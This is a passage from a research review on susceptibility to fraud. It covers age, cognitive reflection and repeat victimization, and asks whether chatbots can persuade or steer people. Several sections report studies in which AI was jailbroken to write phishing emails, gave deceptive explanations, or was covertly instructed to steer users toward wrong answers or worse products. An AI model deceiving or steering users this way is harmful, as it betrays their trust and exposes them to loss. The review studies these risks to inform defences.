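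But older adults seem more willing to report frauds that failed. About 74% of their fraud reports in 2025 involved no loss, and in the 2024 data, they filed such reports at a much higher rate than younger adults. If they are more willing to report fraud in general, the true gap could be larger than 14%. The FTC (2025) leaves open whether older adults are better at avoiding losses, more inclined to report a failed attempt, or both.

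The same uncertainty affects DeLiema and Witt (2022), *Risk Factors and Impact of Financial Fraud on Older Adults*. They analyzed FTC complaints and found that older adults were less likely to report victimization than people aged 30 and younger. They compared people who had lost money with people who had been targeted but lost none, so older people would also look harder to deceive if they were more likely to report failed attempts. Many complaints also omit age. Rijo notes that only about 46% of the 2025 fraud reports included it.

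The FTC can give only a wide range for the full cost of fraud to older adults, because little is known about victims who don't report it. For 2025, the range was $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion. For the upper estimate in the previous year's report, the FTC assumed that complaints captured 2.0% of losses under $1,000 and 6.7% of larger ones. It based those rates on nine legal cases, none with an average loss of $10,000 or more, although the largest losses make up most of the total.

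How much people lose to scams depends partly on how much they have, so larger losses do not necessarily mean that older people are easier to persuade. Novak (2026) notes in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* that baby boomers, who are roughly 62 to 80 years old, hold about 51% of the nation's wealth, compared with 11% for millennials. A fraudster who empties one account containing $400 and another containing $40,000 takes 100 times as much from the second owner, even if both were equally easy to persuade. Fraudsters may also target wealthier people, because they have more reason to spend weeks on someone with a large pension.

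The figures for the oldest people have further problems. Among older adults in 2025, the median loss was $3,000 for scams that began with a phone call and $599 for those that began on social media. In 2024, people aged 80 and over reported far higher losses from scams that began with a phone call than from those that began in any other way. Relatives and carers also filed about 16% of the reports for this age group in 2024. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the age group as a whole, possibly because families step in mainly when a loss is large.

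### Whether older people are victims more often

A 2014 review by Ross, Grossmann and Schryer disputed the common belief that older people fall victim to fraud more than others. Another paper, *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, traces many such claims to news reports, including one that people over 65 made up an eighth of the US population but up to a third of fraud victims. It also notes that some scholars object that survey data don't support the belief.

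In a survey of 1,696 American adults, 41% of those aged 50 and over had lost money to fraud or had sensitive information misused, compared with 35% of those aged 18 to 49 (AARP, 2026). This difference may not mean that older people are easier to persuade, because the question seems to cover people's whole lives. If so, the older group has had decades longer to become victims, and a difference of only 6 percentage points would suggest that their risk in any one year is lower. The comparison is still rough, since fraud has grown so much recently that the earlier decades may have added little risk.

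Even among older people, age doesn't always increase the risk of fraud. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* describes a study of 4,661 people over 50 in which the younger ones were more likely to have been defrauded. The researchers suggested that people take more financial risks when they worry about retirement.

People also differ in how often they encounter fraudsters. *Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society* found that older people were less likely to be victims of fraud overall because they used the internet and shopped online less. Among people with similar internet and shopping habits, the older ones were more likely to be victims. So older people may be easier to deceive in each encounter but have fewer encounters. Comparing people with similar habits can't fully account for exposure, because two people who spend the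 same time online may do different things there.

Older people who never consult a chatbot are safe from its advice, but they might not resist that advice if they asked for it. Any protection they get from staying away will shrink as chatbots spread into banking, shopping and customer service.

### A simulated scam by phone

An experiment can avoid the problem of unreported fraud by exposing people to a scam and recording what they do. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, did this with 644 people in and around Chicago, average age 85.6, who were taking part in a long-running study of aging. In late 2021, they got letters, phone calls and in some cases emails from the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", an invented agency that claimed to have seen unusual activity on a file linked to their Social Security and Medicare benefits.

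| Response | People | Share of all 644 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not answer the calls or phone the agency | 441 | 68.5% |
| Spoke to the agent but were skeptical and gave nothing away | 97 | 15.1% |
| Spoke without skepticism or gave personal information | 106 | 16.4% |

The usual headline figure is that 16.4% of the people targeted were taken in, but most of those targeted never spoke to the agent. Of the 203 who did, 52% were taken in, as were 12 of the 17 who phoned the agency themselves. Not answering the phone protected far more people than seeing through the caller did, although many of those who didn't answer may have been out.

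The definition of being taken in was broad enough to include people who only confirmed that they hadn't changed their account or address, which is a natural reply to a question about suspicious activity. But nearly three-quarters of the people who met the definition gave personal information, and close to 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

Age made no detectable difference within this very old group. The people who were taken in averaged 86.2 years old and the skeptics 85.8, and the two groups were about equally trusting. Those taken in scored lower on financial literacy and on scam awareness, where the gap was about 0.3 points on a 7-point scale. Of those taken in, 14% had dementia, compared with 4% of the skeptics. When Yu and colleagues left out everyone with dementia, those taken in still had the lowest scam awareness, but the differences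 in financial literacy and cognition were no longer reliable.

These results give some support to the first expectation, because knowing about scams seems to have helped people even in their 80s. But they are only correlations, and the experiment had no younger group, so we can't tell whether younger people would have been less willing to confirm an address. Yu and colleagues think their estimate is probably too low, because real fraudsters impersonate real agencies. It could also be too high, because people who have taken part in medical research for years may be unusually willing to answer a stranger's questions.

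*Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams* suggests that age may matter less than how people judge an offer. People's intention to respond depended strongly on how genuine, risky and beneficial the offer seemed, regardless of their age. The researchers recommend aiming warnings at younger and middle-aged adults too, not only older ones.

### Evidence involving AI

Novak points out that the FTC's 2026 report has no data on scams that used AI, so fraud statistics can't yet show whether older people are easier for an AI to persuade. The experimental evidence is also thin. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) found that AI-written phishing emails deceived 12 of 108 older volunteers (11%), but the study had no younger group for comparison.

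In one study that compared ages, the youngest participants did worst, but only at recognizing one kind of scam. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, Tan, See and Kok (2025) asked 78 people to read eight chat conversations and decide which four were scams. Some participants also saw a scam score and an AI's prediction of what a scammer would write next. Participants without this help recognized the authority, investment and love scams at least 94% of the time, but the job scam only 64% of the time. Participants under 25 were about 22 percentage points less likely to recognize the job scam than those aged 25 to 44, after adjusting for AI help, education and other differences.

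Tan and colleagues suggest that younger people have less experience of how employers hire. If so, the result supports the idea that knowledge builds up with age, but a 30-year-old may know as much about hiring as a 70-year-old. The researchers also point to the difficult job market of 2025, which may have made young job seekers more eager to believe an offer.

This study provides weak evidence because it had few participants, used one conversation for each kind of scam, and asked people to judge conversations between others. Doubting someone else's job offer is much easier than doubting one's own. The study tested AI as a defense against scams, so it can't show whether younger people are easier for an AI to persuade. The under-25s were also less likely to find the AI's predictions about the job scam helpful, but the estimated difference of about 84 percentage points is so large that it probably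 reflects the small number of people in the analysis.

Deng and colleagues divided 144 older adults in China into four groups to test AI conversations as fraud training. One group chatted with a language model playing a scammer, another tried to protect a victim played by a model, a third watched a scam unfold, and a fourth only read educational material. The first two groups became better than the readers at identifying signs of fraud, but the advantage had disappeared by a later follow-up. People who identify the signs on a test may also still pay a scammer. The result nevertheless suggests that older people can learn to recognize tactics by practicing with an AI, at least temporarily.

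In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, older readers reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, which suggests they may be warier of AI. That wariness would help only when they know they are dealing with an AI, and it could also make them reject good advice.

Experiments with live conversation are better for finding age differences, because they measure how much people change their views or choices and don't rely on complaints. But they need to be very large, since splitting a sample into an older and a younger half makes the estimated difference in effect between the halves twice as uncertain as the estimated overall effect. The online bookshop experiment found a large overall effect with about 400 people in each version, but it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an age difference only if the effect differed by at least about 18 percentage points between the halves.

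Most persuasion effects on political opinions are far smaller, so an experiment that finds no age difference may easily have missed one. Online samples also tend to contain the older people who are most comfortable with computers. Jones and colleagues mostly tested students, so their findings about learning from a bad adviser may not apply to a 75-year-old.

### Aging, generation and familiarity

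Even a reliable difference in how easily an AI persuades 25-year-olds and 75-year-olds would have at least three possible explanations. The first is aging, which changes a person's memory and mental speed. The second is generation, because people born at about the same time share experiences such as learning to shop before the internet. The third is familiarity with chatbots, which depends on how much someone has used them, so a retired programmer may have more than a young gardener.

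The explanations lead to different forecasts. If older people are easier to persuade because their memory for sources gets worse, today's 25-year-olds will face the same problem in fifty years. If the cause is generational, the age gap should fade as people who grew up online reach old age. If the cause is unfamiliarity with chatbots, a few months of using one might be enough to close the gap. The large age gap in tech-support scams seems to come more from generation or unfamiliarity than from aging, since these scams exploit uncertainty about computers.

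Familiarity with AI could also make people either harder or easier to persuade. People who know more about how AI models work seem less susceptible to persuasion by them. But in the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people came to feel closer to a chatbot and became more willing to take its advice. An older woman who has just started using a chatbot may therefore be warier than her grandson, who has relied on one since school, or she may know less about what it gets wrong.

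### A comparison that could settle it

A good experiment would give adults of all ages the same shopping task and the same amount of money, so that wealth didn't affect how much anyone could lose. Researchers would randomly assign people to a chatbot or a human salesperson, and to receive either honest advice or steering toward a worse product. If older people resisted the salesperson better than younger people did but had no such advantage against the chatbot, their experience with salespeople would not be carrying over to AI. If they did worse against both, cognitive decline would be a more likely explanation than anything specific to AI.

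The researchers should recruit some people who have never used a chatbot and randomly give half of them a month of practice first, to show how familiarity with chatbots affects people of each age. They should also measure processing speed, memory for sources and knowledge of persuasion tactics, and have some participants hear the advice while others read it. A week later, they should ask everyone what they remember about the products and who told them, because a claim may become more persuasive once people forget its source.

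If the effects were similar to those in the bookshop, a study would need about 2,700 participants to detect a 10-point age difference in how well a chatbot steers people. That number covers only the chatbot comparison, with participants split equally between two age groups and between honest advice and steering. Researchers should recruit people by visiting or phoning them, since an online panel would miss many of the people with the least computer experience.

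Separating the effects of aging from those of generation would take much longer. Researchers could repeat the experiment in ten years and compare the new 70-year-olds with today's, while also following the original participants as they age. They would need to keep a copy of the original chatbot, because otherwise a change in the results could just mean that the chatbot had become more persuasive.

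## Do reflective thinkers resist better?

People of the same age differ a lot in how carefully they think. One such difference is in cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a quick intuitive answer before accepting it. Psychologists measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short trick problems. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball.

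The answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Most adults can do this arithmetic, so people who get it wrong usually haven't checked their answer. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites a test of 150 newer problems of this kind, in which 455 people gave the right answer 38% of the time and the tempting one 55%.

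People who do well on such problems are somewhat better at spotting human deception. Hardly anyone has tested whether they also resist chatbots better, so that is much less clear.

### Reflection, enjoyment and intelligence

Need for cognition sounds similar, but it is how much people enjoy thinking, and someone who enjoys hard problems can still wrongly answer 10 cents. Researchers measure it by asking people how well statements describe them. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) gives the example "I would prefer complex to simple problems."

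Intelligence is also a distinct trait, since a clever person may still answer too fast. But it is harder to separate from reflection, because finding the right answer after rejecting the tempting one takes some ability. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both need for cognition and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In their first experiment, no two measured traits had a correlation stronger than 0.19, so people who enjoy thinking were not necessarily good at it.

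The reflection test also works less well because many people have seen the bat-and-ball problem before. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) uses less familiar problems for this reason. Chatbots are a newer threat. ChatGPT-4 got 96% of the 150 problems right, so anyone taking the test at home can score as highly reflective by asking a chatbot.

### Emails, news and scams

The clearest evidence on fraud comes from *Email fraud*, by Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019; a different Jones from the one who studied advisers that were always wrong). They showed 224 students and staff at a British university 18 genuine emails and 18 phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. People classified 68% of the emails correctly. The three most successful phishing emails used the logos of FedEx, Amazon and PayPal. People also tended to reject two genuine emails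 that looked unprofessional.

About half the participants also took the original three-problem reflection test. Their scores correlated at 0.26 with how well they told the two kinds of email apart. With a correlation of that size, about 58% of people who score above average on reflection would also be above average at judging emails, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. That advantage is modest, but none of the personality traits, self-control or working memory reliably predicted performance.

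The researchers scored people on how well they told phishing emails from genuine ones, so someone who called every email fraudulent would catch all 18 phishing emails but get no credit. Reflective people were therefore better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, similarly counted genuine emails that people wrongly rejected separately from phishing emails that fooled them. Many of the experiments on AI persuasion have no similar way to distinguish better judgment from general suspicion.

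There is much more research on false news. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 American studies in which 11,561 people judged whether headlines were true. People with higher reflection scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones (an estimate of 0.66, where the average person's discernment was 1.19). They were also slightly more inclined to call any headline false, but this link was weaker (0.19). Formal education had no reliable link with discernment, though more educated people were slightly more inclined to call headlines true.

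In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, reflection predicted discernment about equally well whether or not people had to hurry. This casts doubt on the idea that reflective people do better simply because they take longer. Reflection also had no reliable link with suspicion. Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the reflection test measures. High scorers may make more effort, but they may also know which cues to trust.

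Reflection did not make people less partisan either. Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to believe headlines that suited their side, and this tendency was slightly stronger among reflective people. Sultan and colleagues advise caution about this last difference because it is small and other large studies have not found it. If it is real, reflection may offer little protection against a persuader that tells people what they want to hear.

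There is less evidence on whether reflective people avoid falling for scams than on whether they recognize them in a test. The review *Victimization mechanisms and countermeasures in telecom network fraud* reports that reflective people are more inclined to verify information and less susceptible to scams. Time limits in fraudulent messages make students more likely to respond, according to research summarized in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*. This fits the idea that some victims would have seen through the scam if they had stopped to think. But people who can spot a fake bank email when a researcher asks them to may not think to look for one when they are busy.

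### Trick problems with a chatbot on hand

Almost no experiments seem to have measured people's cognitive reflection and then had a chatbot try to persuade them in conversation. The two closest studies each omit part of this design.

Shaw and Nave used the trick problems as the task, not to measure how reflective people were. In their first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven of them. Two-thirds could consult a GPT-4o chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Both chatbot figures include people who never consulted it.

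When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Many of them would have given the same wrong answer without help, since people working alone were wrong more than half the time and the chatbot recommended the most common mistake. The 79.8% figure therefore doesn't show an almost complete failure to reflect. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. It means that people with access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers solved nearly a third fewer problems than they would have without it.

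The table shows how three traits related to people's use of the chatbot. Each figure is the change in odds for people one standard deviation higher on the trait.

| Trait | Consulting the chatbot | Following its wrong answers once consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 35% lower | No reliable difference |
| Fluid intelligence | No reliable difference | 77% lower |
| Trust in AI | 64% higher | About 3.5 times as high |

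People who enjoyed thinking (a trait called need for cognition) solved more of the problems on which the chatbot was wrong, but perhaps mainly because they asked it less. Avoiding the chatbot would be less useful to someone who needs its help. But the experiment could have missed a sizable effect of need for cognition on following wrong answers, because the result is compatible with anything from 64% lower odds of following them to 51% higher odds.

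The other study measured cognitive reflection as a trait, but its participants did not converse with the AI. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people judged headlines or trivia before and after seeing an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time. Some people saw only the verdict, and others also saw a one- or two-sentence explanation written by GPT-3. On a 5-point scale, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32.

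Cognitive reflection made no reliable difference to these effects. For the bare verdict on false headlines, the figures rule out a reduction in the effect much larger than one-third for each standard deviation of reflection. Reflective people may still have ended up more accurate, since they could have started with better judgments and changed them just as much.

This study deserves limited weight because GPT-3 is very old, the reflection test had only three problems, and people could not question the AI. The study also mislabels one of its published examples. It marks as true the statement that an aircraft's black box is black, and as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange, which is its real color. That example was a trivia item and the results above concern headlines, but the error raises doubts about the study's fact-checking.

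### Traits and expertise in live conversation

For live conversation, the best evidence on traits comes from StP-II, a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion. Modic, Anderson and Palomäki introduced it in *We will make you like our research* (2018), mainly to measure what makes people comply with fraudulent offers. They cite earlier work in which vulnerability to persuasion came from momentary lapses of judgment and was not directly linked to intelligence.

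In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues gave students the questionnaire after a GPT-4.5 adviser had argued for right or wrong answers to quiz questions. The adviser talked students out of their answer 3.9 percentage points more often for each standard deviation higher they scored on susceptibility. A student one standard deviation above average would therefore have given in about 8 points more often than a student one standard deviation below. The adviser's record made a much larger difference when students got feedback.

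Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, was one of ten traits on the questionnaire, and it predicted the adviser's success as well as the whole questionnaire did. Students who scored higher on it gave in less often, again by 3.9 points per standard deviation. After the researchers corrected for testing ten traits, this result was significant for changes in students' confidence but just missed significance for whether they switched answers (p = 0.054). Students who liked advertising gave in slightly more often, but that link was not significant after the same correction.

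Jones and colleagues suggest that students who dislike effortful thinking were less willing to work through the adviser's dense arguments and answer them. That is plausible, but the researchers did not measure cognitive reflection or intelligence, so the difference may reflect ability rather than enjoyment of thinking. According to *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents*, some misinformation studies find limited or inconsistent links between need for cognition and susceptibility after accounting for ability. Fluid intelligence was also the better predictor of rejecting wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

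Knowing about the subject did not help students resist. Those who rated their expertise in physics, logic or probability more highly were more confident and more accurate on those questions at the start, but the adviser talked them out of their answers about as often as it did other students. For probability, those with higher self-ratings gave in slightly more. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", though, so the result is weak evidence about physicists.

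In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew more about a headline's topic were more likely to believe false headlines after reading a deceptive explanation. The researchers suggest overconfidence as the reason. Another possible reason is that the explanation made people feel knowledgeable, if they rated their knowledge after reading it.

Knowing the particular answer seems to help more than knowing the field. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students and other participants who started with the right answer had an estimated 82% chance of being talked out of it by an AI adviser if they were 50% confident, and a 60% chance if they were 90% confident. Confidence mattered less when they started with a wrong answer (83% and 77%). *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) similarly found that older people accepted an AI's counterarguments more when they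 lacked confidence in a judgment or found it difficult, while their general opinion of AI mattered less. A person's susceptibility may therefore vary more from question to question than a trait questionnaire can show.

### Catching an error or following an argument

The bat-and-ball problem has a tempting wrong answer that nobody has argued for, and people can catch the mistake with a few seconds of checking. A persuasive chatbot can give several paragraphs of reasons, and careful readers may find them convincing because they read carefully. Reflection could therefore affect persuasion in quite different ways, depending on what reflective people do with a claim. The table compares how they and less reflective people would respond.

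| What reflective people mainly do | True claim, well argued | False claim that is only tempting | False claim with a long, plausible argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for errors | Accept it more | Accept it less | Accept it less if they can find the error |
| Follow the argument | Accept it more | Accept it less | Accept it as much or more |
| Argue back | Accept it less | Accept it less | Accept it less |

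Studies of emails and headlines mostly fit the first row, since reflective people were better at recognizing both what was genuine and what was false. But emails and headlines contain little argument, so these studies don't distinguish the first row from the second.

Danry and colleagues provide some support for the second row. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines less when the explanations were logically invalid, meaning the verdict wouldn't follow even if the explanation were true. People were evidently paying some attention to the reasoning. But readers can't detect an invented fact by checking the logic. If the explanation is that an organization has announced a bus tour, the headline may well follow from it, and a reader would have to look up the tour to learn that it doesn't exist.

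The result for students' need for cognition is compatible with the first and third rows. Jones and colleagues' estimate adjusts for whether the adviser was right, so it averages resistance to true and false claims. A student who never changed an answer would count as highly resistant, even if that meant rejecting correct advice.

One of the quiz questions resembled a reflection problem: if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, on what day is the jar half full? The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations, and this question produced nearly half of all the concessions by AI advisers. The advisers never conceded on 11 of the 30 questions. The falsehoods that are easiest to catch by reflection may therefore also be the hardest for a chatbot to defend. If so, experiments with trick problems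 would exaggerate how much reflection helps against the falsehoods that chatbots defend well.

An experiment could separate the three rows by measuring reflection with unfamiliar problems, under supervision so that nobody can ask a chatbot. It should also measure need for cognition and fluid intelligence. A week later, a chatbot would argue to the participants for claims randomly selected to be true or false. Some of the false claims would contain an error that people could find by thinking, and others would depend on invented facts. For each claim, some participants would see only the chatbot's answer, while others would have a full conversation with it.

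If reflective people look for errors, they should do better than others on the false claims that contain an error they can find, even in a long conversation. If they follow arguments, the conversation should shrink or reverse their advantage on claims that depend on invented facts. If they argue back, they should also resist the true claims. A study with one conversation per person would need about 1,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a link as small as 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation. It would need about 5,200 to detect a difference of that size between true and false claims, though several conversations per person would reduce that number.

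Such an experiment still wouldn't test steering that contains no error, such as the bookshop chatbots' flat descriptions of rival books. To resist that, a reader would have to ask why the chatbot described one book so much more warmly than the others, and the bat-and-ball problem doesn't measure whether people ask that.

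## What past fraud victimization says about future risk

Losing money to a fraudster might teach someone to spot the next one, but it might also be a sign that they are easy to deceive, in which case a chatbot with a hidden aim could probably steer them too. Many victims lose money again. They may not have learned from the first fraud, but they may also have been at higher risk from the start, or have heard from more fraudsters afterward.

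### Different frauds, different victims

For the NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006), researchers phoned 165 people who had verifiably lost at least $1,000 to investment fraud or to lottery fraud, in which people pay to collect a prize that doesn't exist. They also phoned 150 randomly selected non-victims over 45.

| | Non-victims | Investment-fraud victims | Lottery-fraud victims |
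|---|---|---|---|
| Live alone | 41% | 28% | 57% |
| Married or living as married | 45% | 69% | 31% |
| Have a college degree | 37% | 69% | 24% |
| Income under $30,000 | 44% | 26% | 62% |
| Finance questions answered correctly | 41% | 58% | 32% |

The two kinds of victim differed from the non-victims in opposite directions. AARP found a similar contrast in a 2010 survey of 723 victims and 1,509 members of the public. Romance-scam victims seem to differ from both groups. *Do You Love Me*, a study of these victims, cites research by Buchanan and Whitty in which people who idealized their romantic partners were more likely to fall for romance scams. That trait probably has little effect on whether someone falls for an investment fraud, such as a fake oil well.

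The profiles partly reflect what each fraud offers, since people need savings to invest and a jackpot appeals most to those short of money. They also reflect whom fraudsters pursue. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-scam operations, most of whom had been forced to work there by traffickers. Operators looked for targets with money who seemed lonely and eager for contact, and dropped anyone who kept raising doubts.

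But the NASD victims came from lists that weren't random samples, and 78% of the non-victims the researchers contacted refused to take part. Random samples show much weaker patterns. *Financial Fraud among Older Americans* (DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 1,268 randomly selected Americans aged 50 and over. In the previous five years, 4.9% had made an investment the researchers classed as fraudulent, and 4.3% had paid to collect a prize. Sex, education, marital status and wealth did not consistently predict who became a victim.

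This survey could easily have missed real differences, because it included only about 60 investment-fraud victims. More than half were counted as victims because they had invested after a free-meal seminar, and such investments aren't always fraudulent.

### What victims know

The NASD researchers found that investment-fraud victims knew more about finance than other people, the opposite of what they had expected. The victims also scored higher than the non-victims who were probably active investors (48%), although that difference was borderline. Similarly, *Predicting Fraud Victimization Using Classical Machine Learning* reports that investors with poor investment knowledge had 55% lower odds of being victims. In the random sample, people with more financial literacy were less likely to have invested with an unknown caller but more likely to have invested after a free-meal seminar.

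However, knowing what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise is different from persuasion knowledge. The NASD researchers suspected that the victims understood investments but not the tactics fraudsters used to sell them. The researchers had drafted questions about how people would respond to fraudulent pitches but cut them to shorten the survey. They also suggested that fraudsters flatter knowledgeable targets by treating them as experts, which makes the targets feel awkward about asking basic questions.

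Knowledge of fraud itself seems more useful. The FINRA Foundation's *Exposed to Scams* (2025) reports that several studies have found that knowing about scams and fraudsters' tactics can help protect people. In Yu and colleagues' simulated phone scam, the people who were taken in had lower scam awareness than the skeptics. But most victim surveys take place after the loss, when victims may know more about fraud than they did before it.

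### How often victims pay again

The best records of repeat victimization come from the scammers themselves. In *Using Scammers' Data to Estimate the Impact*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2024) analyzed nearly 20 years of records from four mail-fraud operations. Of the people who paid at least once, 62% responded to more than one mailing, and 8.8% responded more than 20 times. In *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams*, DeLiema and Langton (2021) found that the 10,000 most frequent victims had each responded between 82 and 562 times. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) found that victims in their 70s and 80s were somewhat more likely to pay again than those in their 50s.

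Victims who responded more than 20 times lost $1,771 on average, or less than $85 per response. Some may never have realized they were dealing with fraudsters. Someone who sends a psychic $40 every few months may think they are paying for a service and so learn nothing from the loss.

Surveys of the general population find less repetition. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (2021), 1.25% of American adults, or about 3 million people, were victims of financial fraud within a year. About 95% of them experienced only one type of fraud, though possibly more than once. The other 156,700 experienced two or more types. If the types of fraud occurred independently, we would expect at most about 20,000 such victims. So victims of one type were much more likely than other people to be victims of another.

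### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of people have a 30% chance of being defrauded in any year, everyone else has a 5% chance, and nobody's risk ever changes. Out of 1,000 people, 75 become victims in the first year. The table shows what happens in the second year to those 75 and to the other 925.

| First year | High-risk people | Low-risk people | Defrauded in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
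| 75 victims | 30 | 45 | 15% |
| 925 non-victims | 70 | 855 | 7% |

People defrauded in the first year are about twice as likely as the others to be defrauded in the second, even though the first fraud neither taught them anything nor made them more vulnerable. The whole difference arises because high-risk people make up 40% of the first-year victims but only 8% of the non-victims.

Now suppose that victims learn something from the first fraud, and each cuts their risk by a third. Their average risk falls from 15% to 10%, still higher than the non-victims' 7%. A researcher who saw only the 10% and 7% rates might conclude that victims don't learn. Victims would have to cut their risk by more than half to match the non-victims' rate.

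The opposite effect can produce almost the same figures. If everyone started with a 7.5% risk and being defrauded doubled it, perhaps by leaving victims desperate to recover their money, the second-year rates would be 15% for victims and 7.5% for everyone else. So we can't tell from repeat rates alone whether victims learn, become more vulnerable or stay the same.

### Four explanations for repeat victimization

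Some people may have lasting traits that make them easier to deceive. In an AARP study of investors, 60% of known fraud victims agreed that acquiring money is among life's most important achievements, compared with 41% of other investors. Among older Canadians surveyed by Judges and colleagues, fraud victims scored lower than non-victims on conscientiousness and on honesty-humility, a trait that includes sincerity and modesty. But the victims in both studies were surveyed after the fraud, which could have affected their answers.

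*Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring vulnerability first. In 2018, 304 Americans answered six questions about how vulnerable they felt in managing their money. By 2022, 12.5% of the most vulnerable third had reported a fraud, compared with 1.9% of the least vulnerable third. The researchers had excluded anyone who reported an earlier fraud, so earlier frauds probably don't explain the difference. However, only 19 participants became victims, and feeling vulnerable about money may reflect circumstances as much as character.

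Circumstances such as loneliness, bereavement and debt could also put people at risk for a few years. In the NASD survey, 35% of lottery-fraud victims had lost a spouse or partner, compared with 9% of non-victims. Victims were also more likely to worry about being lonely (39% compared with 21%) and owing money (61% compared with 34%). Fraud doesn't cause widowhood, but it can cause debt, so the last difference may be partly a result of the crime.

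In *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 934 known victims and found that people reported more frauds if they were lonelier, answered calls from unknown numbers or opened all their mail. But the published version of *Financial Fraud Among Older Americans* found that having few social ties was not a significant risk factor in its random sample. Depression, which the researchers measured before the frauds took place, was a more consistent predictor.

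A third explanation is that criminals reuse lists of victims. ConsumerAffairs' *If you have been a scam victim, you're likely to be targeted* reports that scammers buy, sell and share these lists because they expect past victims to respond again. DeLiema, Langton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* that the mail-fraud operations recorded people's names, addresses and ages, and how often they paid.

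Someone on such a list could become much better at spotting fraud and still face a higher risk of being defrauded. Suppose a woman gets four fraudulent offers a year and has a 5% chance of accepting each one. Her chance of accepting at least one in a year is about 19%. After she accepts one, her name goes on a list and she gets 40 offers a year, but she is now much warier and has only a 1% chance of accepting each. Her yearly risk rises to about 33%.

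*Who's at Risk and Why* (Hu, Andrade and Chen, 2025), a study of 8,151 people in China aged 57 and over, found that earlier fraud experience was linked to more exposure to fraud and larger losses. The link with exposure fits the explanation about lists, but habits such as answering every call could also explain it. More socially active people had more exposure to fraud but smaller losses, so the people fraudsters reach most often aren't always the easiest to deceive.

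Finally, some people are more willing than others to admit a loss. In the NASD survey, 20% to 60% of verified victims admitted being defrauded, depending on the question's wording. In AARP's 2010 survey, 37% of verified victims over 55 admitted it, compared with 56% of younger ones, according to Senior Housing News' *Senior Fraud Cases are Underreported, Says New AARP Study* (2011). However, Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) found no significant link between age and complaining about a fraud, though better-educated victims complained more.

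These differences can make fraud look more repetitive than it is. If everyone had a 10% yearly risk but half of all people never admitted a loss, 10% of those who reported a fraud last year would report another this year, compared with only about 5% of everyone else. Criminals' records avoid this problem, but they don't include people who received the mailings and never paid.

The four explanations can all be true at once, and there is little research on how much each contributes. Snyder and Golladay (2024), in *It Happened Again*, compared one-time and repeat victims in an American national survey. They found some support for the idea that one fraud changes a person's later risk, and less for the idea that victims differed from the start. But this comparison leaves out people who avoided fraud, and it can't easily separate a change in victims from a change in how often criminals contact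 them.

### Whether victims can learn

The most direct evidence comes from a randomized trial by DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization*. One group of older mail fraud victims got a letter from the US Postal Inspection Service telling them that they had paid a scammer, that other scammers might target them, and how to spot a mail scam. A second group got the letter and five more mailings, and a control group got nothing. The campaign significantly reduced repeat victimization.

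Because the researchers assigned people at random, the groups should have had similar traits and circumstances and appeared on similar numbers of lists. So at least some victims can learn to protect themselves, and they evidently hadn't learned all they could from the loss itself. The trial can't show which part of the letter helped. Learning that they had paid a scammer may have mattered most. Similarly, Sagarin and colleagues' students resisted best after finding out that an advertisement had just fooled them.

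Lottery-fraud victims in the NASD survey were more likely than non-victims to say they relied on their own judgment because professionals often can't be trusted. If being defrauded taught them this, it may also have discouraged them from asking someone who could have warned them about the next fraud.

### Experience of persuading others

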